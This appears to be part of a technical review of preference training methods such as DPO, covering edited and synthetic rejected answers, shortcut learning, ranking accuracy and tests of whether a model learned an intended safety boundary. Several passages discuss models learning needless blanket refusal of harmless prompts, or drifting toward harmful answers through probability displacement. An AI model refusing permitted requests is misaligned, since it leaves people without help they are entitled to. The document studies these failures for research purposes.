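| Chosen / rejected | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision / own answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
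| Better / worse of two own answers | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Better / worse of other models' answers | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.30 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo's fresh answer / own answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

APO-zero is a loss they designed. With s(y) for the implicit reward, it is

−σ( s(y⁺) ) + σ( s(y⁻) )

APO-zero gives each answer its own weight, σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), where s is the answer's implicit reward. The weight is largest at s = 0. Suppose both answers have lost probability, so that the implicit reward is −1 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. DPO would still give both the same weight. APO-zero pushes the chosen answer up with a weight of 0.20 and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.05, which works against displacement.

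In both the first and last rows, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answer and the rejected answer came from the model being trained. Training helped when GPT-4-turbo revised the model's answer and did harm when it wrote a new one, even though the training curves looked much alike. This fits the earlier evidence on source cues, but a revised answer is also closer to what the model would write anyway, which could help by itself.

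It is much less clear whether revisions beat ordinary on-policy pairs. The revisions led by 7.65 to 4.65 in June but only by 5.95 to 5.35 in August, and each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen using the benchmark itself. With DPO, the on-policy pairs did better both times. They also did better on AlpacaEval, gaining 7.6 points with their best loss function, against 5.1 for the revisions.

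### Correcting the first mistake

Later work makes smaller revisions and places them where the answer first goes wrong. Translators routinely produce such pairs when they correct machine output, and *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) uses the corrected version as chosen and the original as rejected. For maths, *MDPO* (2025) has GPT-4 find the first calculation error in a sampled solution, correct that step and continue to a final answer.

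*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen et al., 2026) trains Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese but answer in English. When the model begins reasoning in English, an editor replaces the first wrong tokens with Chinese ones. The model continues from there, and the editor makes another correction at the next violation. Edits average fewer than two tokens. Training raises the probability of only the replacement tokens, while a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions for the rest of the text close to the original model's.

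| Training | Follows trained instruction types | Follows new instruction types | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning on the whole edited texts | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning on a GPT model's texts | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Edits only, collected once | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Edits only, collected throughout training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The second and fifth rows use the same texts, so the gain from 40% to 87% comes from applying the loss only to the edits. Continuing to collect edits helped with the instructions used in training but halved compliance with new kinds of instructions, perhaps because the model became specialised.

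So a two-token edit ruined one model and improved another. In Yakovleva and colleagues' experiment, the edit corrected the model's own mistake, and training did not push down the probability of any rejected answer. They write out a DPO version that uses the original tokens as the rejected answer, but leave testing it to future work. Until someone tests it, their result supports training on small corrections but provides little evidence about small rejected answers.

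### Corrupted steps in mathematics

Artificial errors are easy to make in maths, because a solution comes in steps that can be corrupted individually. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) split the 7,473 worked solutions in the GSM8K training set into steps and replaced every digit in a step with a random one, so "3 × 12 = 36" might become "7 × 40 = 91". Each training example gives the model the question and the correct steps so far, with the true next step as the chosen answer and the scrambled one as the rejected answer.

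Falcon2-11B solved 54.7% of the test problems before training, 55.4% after fine-tuning on the correct steps, and 58.9% after DPO with scrambled digits. It reached 59.3% with three scrambled versions of each step. It also improved on algebra questions from another dataset (31.5% to 35.0%), but not on science questions.

Lahlou and colleagues also had weaker models write the rejected steps, and the best of these runs reached 56.1%. Because a weak model's step may well be correct, they scrambled the digits in those runs too, so the results don't compare natural errors with artificial ones.

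Length is one likely reason that scrambled digits helped while swapped tokens were ruinous. Each rejected answer here is a single step that ends soon after the damage, so there is little good text for training to make less likely. The model may learn only to take numbers from the problem, rather than to check calculations. It can reject "7 × 40 = 91" without doing any arithmetic, because neither 7 nor 40 appears in the problem. Taking numbers from the problem is still useful for a model that gets almost half of its word problems wrong.

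In *Self-Explore* (2024), DPO made the model much worse when the rejected solutions kept their last line, "The answer is Y". The model began to give final answers unrelated to its reasoning. The paper suggests that seeing a definite answer in both the chosen and rejected solutions may have confused the model. A more specific explanation is that Y usually does follow from the faulty steps, so training against it teaches the model not to draw the conclusion its reasoning supports. *Self-Explore* fixed the problem by cutting the last line from every rejected solution. According to *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Step-DPO cuts earlier still and compares only the first wrong step with a correct one.

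In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had the model make its own errors after a known point. They cut a correct solution at a random step and let the model continue at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The temperature started at 1.1 and rose by 0.05 per step up to 1.4, because a constantly high temperature produced garbled text. They kept the continuations that reached a wrong answer and applied the loss only to the steps after the cut.

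They added these pairs to ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions and compared the mixture with a similar number of ordinary pairs alone. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and MATH.

| Starting model | Before DPO | Natural errors only | Natural and induced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, own fine-tuning | 76.8 / 43.2 | 79.0 / 45.7 | 80.1 / 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 / 28.2 | 81.4 / 29.0 | 81.7 / 29.3 |
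| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.1 / 39.3 | 78.3 / 41.1 | 80.4 / 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 86.4 / 55.8 | 88.2 / 57.5 | 88.5 / 58.1 |

The mixture won all eight comparisons, some by very little, and the baseline here did use natural errors. But the induced errors also share their opening steps with the chosen solution, which may be why they helped. Continuing from the same point in the solution at normal temperature, and keeping the failures, would have shown whether the higher temperature adds anything.

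### Do artificial errors resemble real ones?

The most direct evidence comes from outside preference training. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted wrong steps into worked solutions to multiplication problems and small sudokus, following each with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained three small models to produce that phrase and the correct step, but not the wrong one. Then they gave each model a solution that stopped right after an error and checked whether it flagged the error. Some of the errors were injected, and others came from a copy of the model trained without injected errors.

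| Task and model | Noticed injected errors | Noticed natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5 | 94% | 8% |
| Multiplication, Gemma 3 | 83% | 20% |
| Multiplication, Qwen2.5 | 100% | 78% |

In the last case, the model corrected only 40% of the natural errors, and a quarter of the time it repeated the same mistake.

The injected errors were realistic. The team modelled them on real ones, such as forgotten carries and digits that were slightly off. For 99 of 100 natural multiplication errors by Gemma 3, the program produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. Wu, Kapur and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters. The injected errors fall at random places, so most of them are probably in calculations the model can do, where a wrong result stands out. The model's own errors are in calculations it can't do. A model that has learned to notice surprising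 numbers will therefore catch the injected errors but miss its own.

Rejected steps with random errors should have the same weakness in DPO, because a model that already assigns a low probability to the corrupted step has little to learn from it. The size of the effect may differ, since DPO trains the model to rank two answers rather than to point out a mistake.

### Prompted mistakes and altered pictures

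Developers can also ask a capable model to write a plausible mistake, rather than corrupting a text mechanically. *LiteSearch-VL* (2026) does this for a small agent that answers questions about images by searching. Given a correct next step, GPT-5 writes a bad alternative of a specified kind that a competent but imperfect small model might produce.

The instructions tell GPT-5 to avoid common problems. It must not give the mistake away with phrases like "even though" or "I might mistakenly", write a strawman, or mention the correct final answer. A program then removes steps that break the rules it can check. Without these precautions, the agent could learn to avoid the words "I might mistakenly" and still choose the wrong tool. But a filter for known phrases can miss other giveaways. The mistakes are also GPT-5's guesses about what a small model gets wrong, while sampling the small model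 would show the mistakes it actually makes.

Work on describing images has moved towards using rejected answers sampled from the model itself. The most common fault in these descriptions is hallucination, such as mentioning a toaster that isn't in the photo. Adding a toaster to a correct caption is an easy edit, but the model might never have made that mistake. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) gives the model a cue about what the image contains, samples several answers, and has a judge pick one that sticks to the image and one that doesn't. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) starts from existing pairs and checks whether the chosen answer is better grounded in the image. If two judge models both judge that it isn't, a third model repairs the chosen answer and leaves the rejected one unchanged.

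Developers can also edit the image and leave the caption unchanged. If they remove a toaster from the image, a caption that mentions the toaster is right for the original and wrong for the edited version. Because the wording is identical, the model can only distinguish the two cases by using the image. However, the two sides no longer share a prompt, so the normalising constant Z(x) doesn't cancel as it does in standard DPO.

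### Edits for reward models

Near-identical pairs are safer for training a reward model, because it only scores answers and a small edit can't shift probability to an unwanted third answer. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, and then to rewrite answers to improve or worsen one of them.

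The researchers expected the edits to leave traces, such as the extra length that often comes with a clearer answer. So they also placed pairs of edited and original answers under an unrelated question and labelled them as ties. For example, a clear explanation of wifi hotspots is no better than a muddled one when the question is about boiling eggs. If the reward model still scores the longer explanation higher, training on the tie label corrects this, because the loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible labels and is smallest when the scores are equal. This method doesn't require knowing in advance which traces the editor leaves.

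On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, a 9B Gemma model trained this way scored 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training on the same UltraFeedback data. Its score on safety questions rose from 77.5% to 87.1%, while its score on ordinary chat fell by 0.4 points. Training on edits without any tied pairs did worse than every version that included them. When the reward model picked the best of several answers by another model, fewer of the chosen answers to harmful prompts were harmful, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed about the same. This is rare direct evidence that edited pairs can improve safety without encouraging blanket refusal, although the edits trained the reward model and not the model that writes the answers.

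### Breaking the rule of a puzzle

In the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *DIARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) trained models with DPO to prefer the correct grid to a wrong one. They made the wrong grids in three ways. The first was to alter the correct grid, for example by shifting it, thinning its shapes or adding 5% noise. The second was to reverse common pieces of the program that solves the puzzle. The third was to have GPT-5.4 rewrite the puzzle's rule into something close to its opposite.

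The reported average gain over fine-tuning alone is 2.48 points, for three models on six benchmarks. This figure uses the best-performing kind of wrong grid for each model and benchmark. Using any one way of altering the grids throughout gives an average gain of 1.7 to 2.0 points. Much of the 2.48-point gain also comes from one benchmark that, judging by its scores, has only 46 puzzles. An increase of 8.7 points there means four more puzzles solved. Without this benchmark, the average gain drops to about 1.7 points.

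On the original ARC benchmark, the three methods gave these results (the best version of each):

| Model | Fine-tuning only | Altered grid | Reversed program | Rule rewritten by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 61.5 | 60.3 | 60.1 |
| Minitron-8B | 71.3 | 71.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.3 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.0 |

Breaking the rule didn't work better than spoiling the picture, which suggests the models weren't learning the rules from these contrasts. Llama's best result came from random noise and swapped pixels, which a model can often spot without knowing the rule. With 200 puzzles edited by GPT-5.4, all three models did worse than with 100, and Llama did worse than with no DPO at all. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 kept making the same few types of change, such as outlining a shape, and think the models learned those types. The scores recovered with 400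 puzzles.

Training still improved both steps of the full system, which generates many candidate grids and then picks one. Yang and colleagues didn't train on the models' own failed grids, which would have been easy to collect and certain to be wrong. They do note that for one puzzle, removing small filled regions from a correct grid resembled a real model error, where the model fails to fill those regions. Training on such edits fixed the error on that puzzle.

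### Telling the lesson from the trace

A simple test of an edited pair is how little knowledge it takes to identify the rejected answer. Swapped tokens can be spotted from grammar alone, and scrambled digits by a quick check against the problem, so these pairs mostly teach a model to detect the damage. An answer taken from a different question is better, because the text itself has no flaws and the model has to use the prompt. "Guess your neighbour's password" also passes the test, because it is as fluent as the version with "ask" and only its meaning makes it unacceptable.

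Passing this test isn't enough if the model would never have made the mistake. Corrections of the model's own failures, with the rejected text cut off soon after it goes wrong, best avoid this problem. But the editor's habits then mark the chosen answer instead of the rejected one, like the line about Paris as a culinary capital.

Srivastava and colleagues reduce this problem by using the editor both to improve answers and to spoil them. If the editor wrote half of the chosen answers and half of the rejected ones, then by Curci and colleagues' formula, guessing the label from the editor's style is right only 50% of the time. This works only if the editor's style is the same when it improves an answer as when it spoils one. If a model adds a flourish whenever it improves an answer and drops a sentence whenever it spoils one, the label can still be guessed from those edits.

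## How can one tell whether the model learned the intended boundary?

During DPO, the loss falls and the margin grows whether a model is learning when to refuse or only learning to recognise an editor's style. Held-out pairs from the same dataset can't distinguish the two cases, because they contain the same clues. A team needs test pairs in which the intended difference and the likely shortcuts favour different answers, and it also needs to read what the model writes.

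### What a low loss guarantees

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the trained model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, because the margin measures only how the two probabilities have changed relative to the reference model. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. Most of the open chat models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. Zephyr-7B, which was trained with DPO, ranked 42% of the pairs in one dataset correctly, or 54% after they divided each log-probability by the answer's length. A policy that minimised the DPO loss exactly would score at least 86% on either measure.

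Their explanation is short. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer exp(c) times as probable as the chosen one. Then the trained model ranks the pair correctly only if its loss on that pair is at most

log( 1 + exp(−βc) )

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1 and c = 5, the loss has to fall to 0.47 before a wrongly ranked pair changes order. With the reference log-probabilities of −100 and −60 from the first section's example, c is 40 and the loss has to fall to 0.018. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a Pythia model on HH-RLHF, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had changed order by the time the validation loss was lowest. Training mostly widened the margin in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

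Ranking accuracy is a poor measure of behaviour, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend it as one. A long answer has a lower total probability than a short one almost regardless of quality, and the pairs that were hardest to correct were also much longer. A model can give one particular 200-word refusal a lower probability than "Sure, try this" and still refuse nearly every time, because it spreads its probability over many different refusals.

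### Ranking an answer is easier than writing it

A model can also rank answers almost perfectly yet be unable to produce a good one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1B Pythia model on pairs of routes through a network of points. The chosen routes were Hamiltonian cycles, which visit every point once and return to the start, and the rejected ones weren't. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, but the model never succeeded in writing a Hamiltonian cycle when asked, even for networks in its training set.

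A model can provably separate all right answers from all wrong ones by a margin δ while the total probability of the right answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and a margin of 1, the factor is at most about 22,000. If the reference model finds a cycle once in a trillion attempts, the trained model might still find one only once in 45 million.

Most chat models already write both refusals and harmful answers, so the gap is rarely this extreme for safety. But it also appears in ordinary training. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate over one pass of DPO. Both rose at first, but as the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving at that point, so a team that chose its checkpoint by validation loss would have missed the decline. *Understanding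 the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) similarly reports that models trained offline classified 60% to 70% of preference pairs correctly, well above models trained online, but wrote worse answers.

### How far the implicit reward generalises

The implicit reward can also fail on new pairs. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared it with an explicit (separately trained) reward model. They trained both on the same data, using three base models and three random seeds, and tested them on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on held-out pairs, which is practically a tie, and in more than 90% on the other datasets. On those other datasets, the average difference in accuracy was only about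 3 points and the largest was 7.

Even a small difference can matter if the scores feed back into training. After one round of DPO, a 2B Gemma model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 10.1%. Lin and colleagues then ran two more rounds on new answers from the model, and the win rate reached 13.9% when the explicit reward model judged those answers but only 11.1% when the implicit reward did. Methods that use the implicit reward to find hard negatives also depend on its scores.

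Razin, Lin and colleagues trace the weakness to wording. They wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the model had learned to rank paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement. The softmax may explain this, because raising the probability of "Yes" lowers that of other words likely in the same place, including its synonyms.

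Memorising the wording is unusually easy in this experiment because it uses only eight answers across all prompts. In Ren and Sutherland's runs on ordinary data, the preference did extend to paraphrases. Razin, Lin and colleagues' results on public datasets are also less dramatic. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over six base models.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
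|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on held-out accuracy. The implicit reward got 97% of pairs right when they came from the training source, but was close to guessing on maths pairs from another source. In the third row the implicit reward did better, so the explicit reward isn't more robust to every kind of change. Lin and colleagues' datasets were mostly chat, web questions and summaries, which may be why they found the explicit reward so consistently better.

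### Which features predict the label?

Some shortcuts can be detected before training. If a simple classifier can separate chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly, as one could when GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer, the pairs probably contain a shortcut, though the classifier's score doesn't show what it is.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check this. The method turns both answers in a pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a complicated signal into a few recurring parts, represents each difference with about 4 of 32 features. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature, and a second model checks the description on other pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred,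 with the difference in length held constant.

The first steps need no labels, so a team can run them as soon as it has generated the answers. They show what the pairs could teach at all. In PRISM, whose answers come from 21 models, the two answers tend to differ in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the candidates with instructions to express diverse values, and the answers differ mostly in content. The last step shows what the labels reward:

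| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Mixing LMArena with HH-RLHF would train a model both to refuse and not to refuse. Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the last row and found that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. Political preference seems unlikely to explain the result, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these pairs could still learn to avoid sustainability where it is relevant.

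To test whether the refusal feature affects training, researchers swapped the labels in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, so that the refusal won. A reward model trained on the original data picked the right answer on 8.9% of safety questions, where random guessing would get 25%. A model trained on the swapped data got 46.2% right, with no clear loss on other subjects.

The method misses much of what the labels reward, since its features recover about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance. Movva and colleagues left out maths and coding questions because text embeddings probably don't capture correctness. The embeddings also cover only the answers, so refusing to help a burglar and refusing to help someone locked out of their own router may count as the same feature, although they lie on opposite sides of the intended boundary. An earlier method, *Inverse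 Constitutional AI* (2024), compresses preference data into written principles. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, it found fewer significant preferences and missed the dislike of refusals in LMArena.

### Removing and reversing the clue

After training, the most informative test breaks the link between a suspected clue and the right answer. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model recommends one of two hotels. The better hotel depends mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, don't affect quality, but in the training data they usually favour the better hotel. The researchers trained two models with DPO and tested them on the same hotels three times, changing only the seven details.

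| Model | Details as in training | Details unrelated to quality | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97.8% | 73.4% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.1% | 60.9% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with 2,000 ties added | 97.9% | 95.8% | 95.3% |

An ordinary held-out test corresponds to the first column, where all three models look equally good. The larger model relied more on the irrelevant details, though its figures come from a single run. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) shows for a simplified class of models that this reliance comes from the distribution of the pairs, regardless of how many there are. It arises when a clue is more common in chosen answers or correlated with a feature that matters.

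The ties in the last row are two copies of the same hotel profile with different irrelevant details, labelled at random. They also give a second measure of how much the model relies on those details, because a model that ignores them should give both copies the same implicit reward. Before training on ties, the squared margin between such copies averaged 27.4. Retraining from the start with 2,000 ties cut it to 0.5. Continuing to train the finished model on the ties raised accuracy with unrelated details from 73.4% to 86.9%, which on its own would have suggested that the problem was largely fixed, but the squared margin rose to 32.8.

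The middle column of the table also matters, because a model that had learned to prefer old buildings and small lobbies would do well when the details are reversed and poorly when they are unrelated.

Real datasets rarely allow such exact control, but two easier checks come close. *UNMASK* (2026) sorts existing text-classification examples by whether a clue is present and whether the correct label agrees with it. The most revealing examples have the clue but the opposite label. For preference data, this could mean collecting the few pairs in which the safe answer is shorter. *DynaCF* rewrites the chosen answer to neutralise its formatting, length or tone, leaves the prompt and the rejected answer unchanged, and records how far a reward model's margin moves and whether the preference flips. If the margin goes from 2.0 to −0.5, it has moved by 2.5 and the preference has flipped. With an implicit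 reward, a flip is harder to interpret, because the paraphrase experiment suggests that any rewording could cause one.

### A worked example with safety and length

In this invented example, the chosen answer in every training pair is safe and long, and the rejected one is unsafe and short. A team then writes 400 test pairs, 100 for each of the four combinations of the two properties. The margin is a times the difference in safety plus b times the difference in length, where each difference is +1, 0 or −1, and σ(margin) is the chance that the model ranks the first answer higher. One model has learned only safety (a = 3, b = 0), another only length (a = 0, b = 3), and a third both (a = b = 1.5).

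| Test pairs | What the team counts | Learned safety | Learned length | Learned both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer longer | Safe answer ranked higher | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Same length | Safe answer ranked higher | 95 | 50 | 82 |
| Safe answer shorter | Safe answer ranked higher | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| Equally safe | Longer answer ranked higher | 50 | 95 | 82 |

The models score about the same in the first row, which matches the training data, and differ most in the third. The standard error of a count near 50 is 5, so 100 pairs are plenty to detect differences this large, but not enough to detect a mild shortcut. A model with a = 2.7 and b = 0.3 would score about 92 in the third row, and the team would need around 1,000 pairs per cell to reliably distinguish that from 95.

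If every safe answer in the test is a refusal, a model that always prefers refusals will also get perfect scores in the first column. The test therefore also needs harmless prompts, such as the one about resetting one's own router, where the model should prefer the helpful answer to the refusal.

### Third answers and samples

All of these tests compare supplied answers, so they can miss probability moving to other answers. To check for this, a team can track the probabilities of several fixed answers to each held-out prompt during training: the chosen one, the rejected one, a paraphrase of each, and one that nobody wants. In the neighbour's wifi example, the unwanted answer could be a guide to cracking the password. If the guide becomes more probable while the chosen and rejected answers both become less probable, training has caused harmful displacement, even if the margin between those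 two looks good. Before training, the CHES score can flag pairs likely to cause this.

But a fixed answer is only one of many ways to refuse or comply, so its probability can fall while the total probability of refusing rises. Only sampling measures that total, so the team would sample answers to harmful and harmless prompts. It would count harmful compliance and needless refusals separately, since a single safety score can improve just because the model refuses everything. If the team suspects that the model uses length as a shortcut, it could repeat the prompts with a request for a one-sentence answer and check whether harmful compliance rises. Rare failures take many samples to detect, since even 300 independent samples with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

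### An experiment that isolates the rejected answer

A team could test what a source of rejected answers teaches by keeping the prompts and chosen answers fixed and changing only that source. Five sources would cover most of current practice: the model itself, a smaller model, a stronger model told to misbehave, edited copies of the chosen answers, and answers that people rejected. A judge that doesn't know the source would confirm that each rejected answer is unsafe and match the sources on overall quality. Each source would then need three kinds of pairs.

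| Pairs | Chosen | Rejected | Expected if safety drives the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Safe answer | Unsafe answer from the source | Less harmful compliance |
| Reversed | Unsafe answer from the source | Safe answer | More harmful compliance |
| Equal | Safe answer | Equally safe answer from the source | Little change |

If the equal pairs change behaviour as much as the standard ones, the model is responding to signs of where each answer came from. If harmful compliance rises with both standard and reversed pairs, displacement or some other side effect of DPO is a more likely cause than the content of the labels. With three seeds per condition, the experiment needs 45 training runs, plus a few that only fine-tune on the chosen answers, which is practical for small models. Detecting a change in harmful compliance from 20% to 15% would take about 1,000 test prompts per condition.

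This design has two problems with no perfect solution. Matching on quality selects a tiny model's best answers and perhaps a large model's worst, so they no longer represent what each source normally produces. Running an unmatched version as well would show how much this matters. Different rejected answers also move the model different distances from the reference model in the same number of steps. How the model ranks answers and what it writes can diverge as that distance grows, so the team should compare the sources at equal KL divergence as well as at the end of training.

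No study discussed so far combines all these elements. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* uses data close to what is needed, but it measures coding success. *More is Less* tests safety directly, but people had judged only one of its two comparable sets of rejected answers. Geng and colleagues tested both reversed and equal pairs, but for bold headings. The sycophancy study also reversed its labels, but when it compared pairs of models, it changed the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones.

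Moya, Matlia and colleagues have the best test of the boundary, with the clue aligned, unrelated and reversed, a shared training procedure, and three seeds for the Llama model. But they compared ways of selecting ties and didn't vary the source of the rejected answers. Their accuracy figures come from the implicit reward, so they don't show which hotel the models would recommend in generated text.
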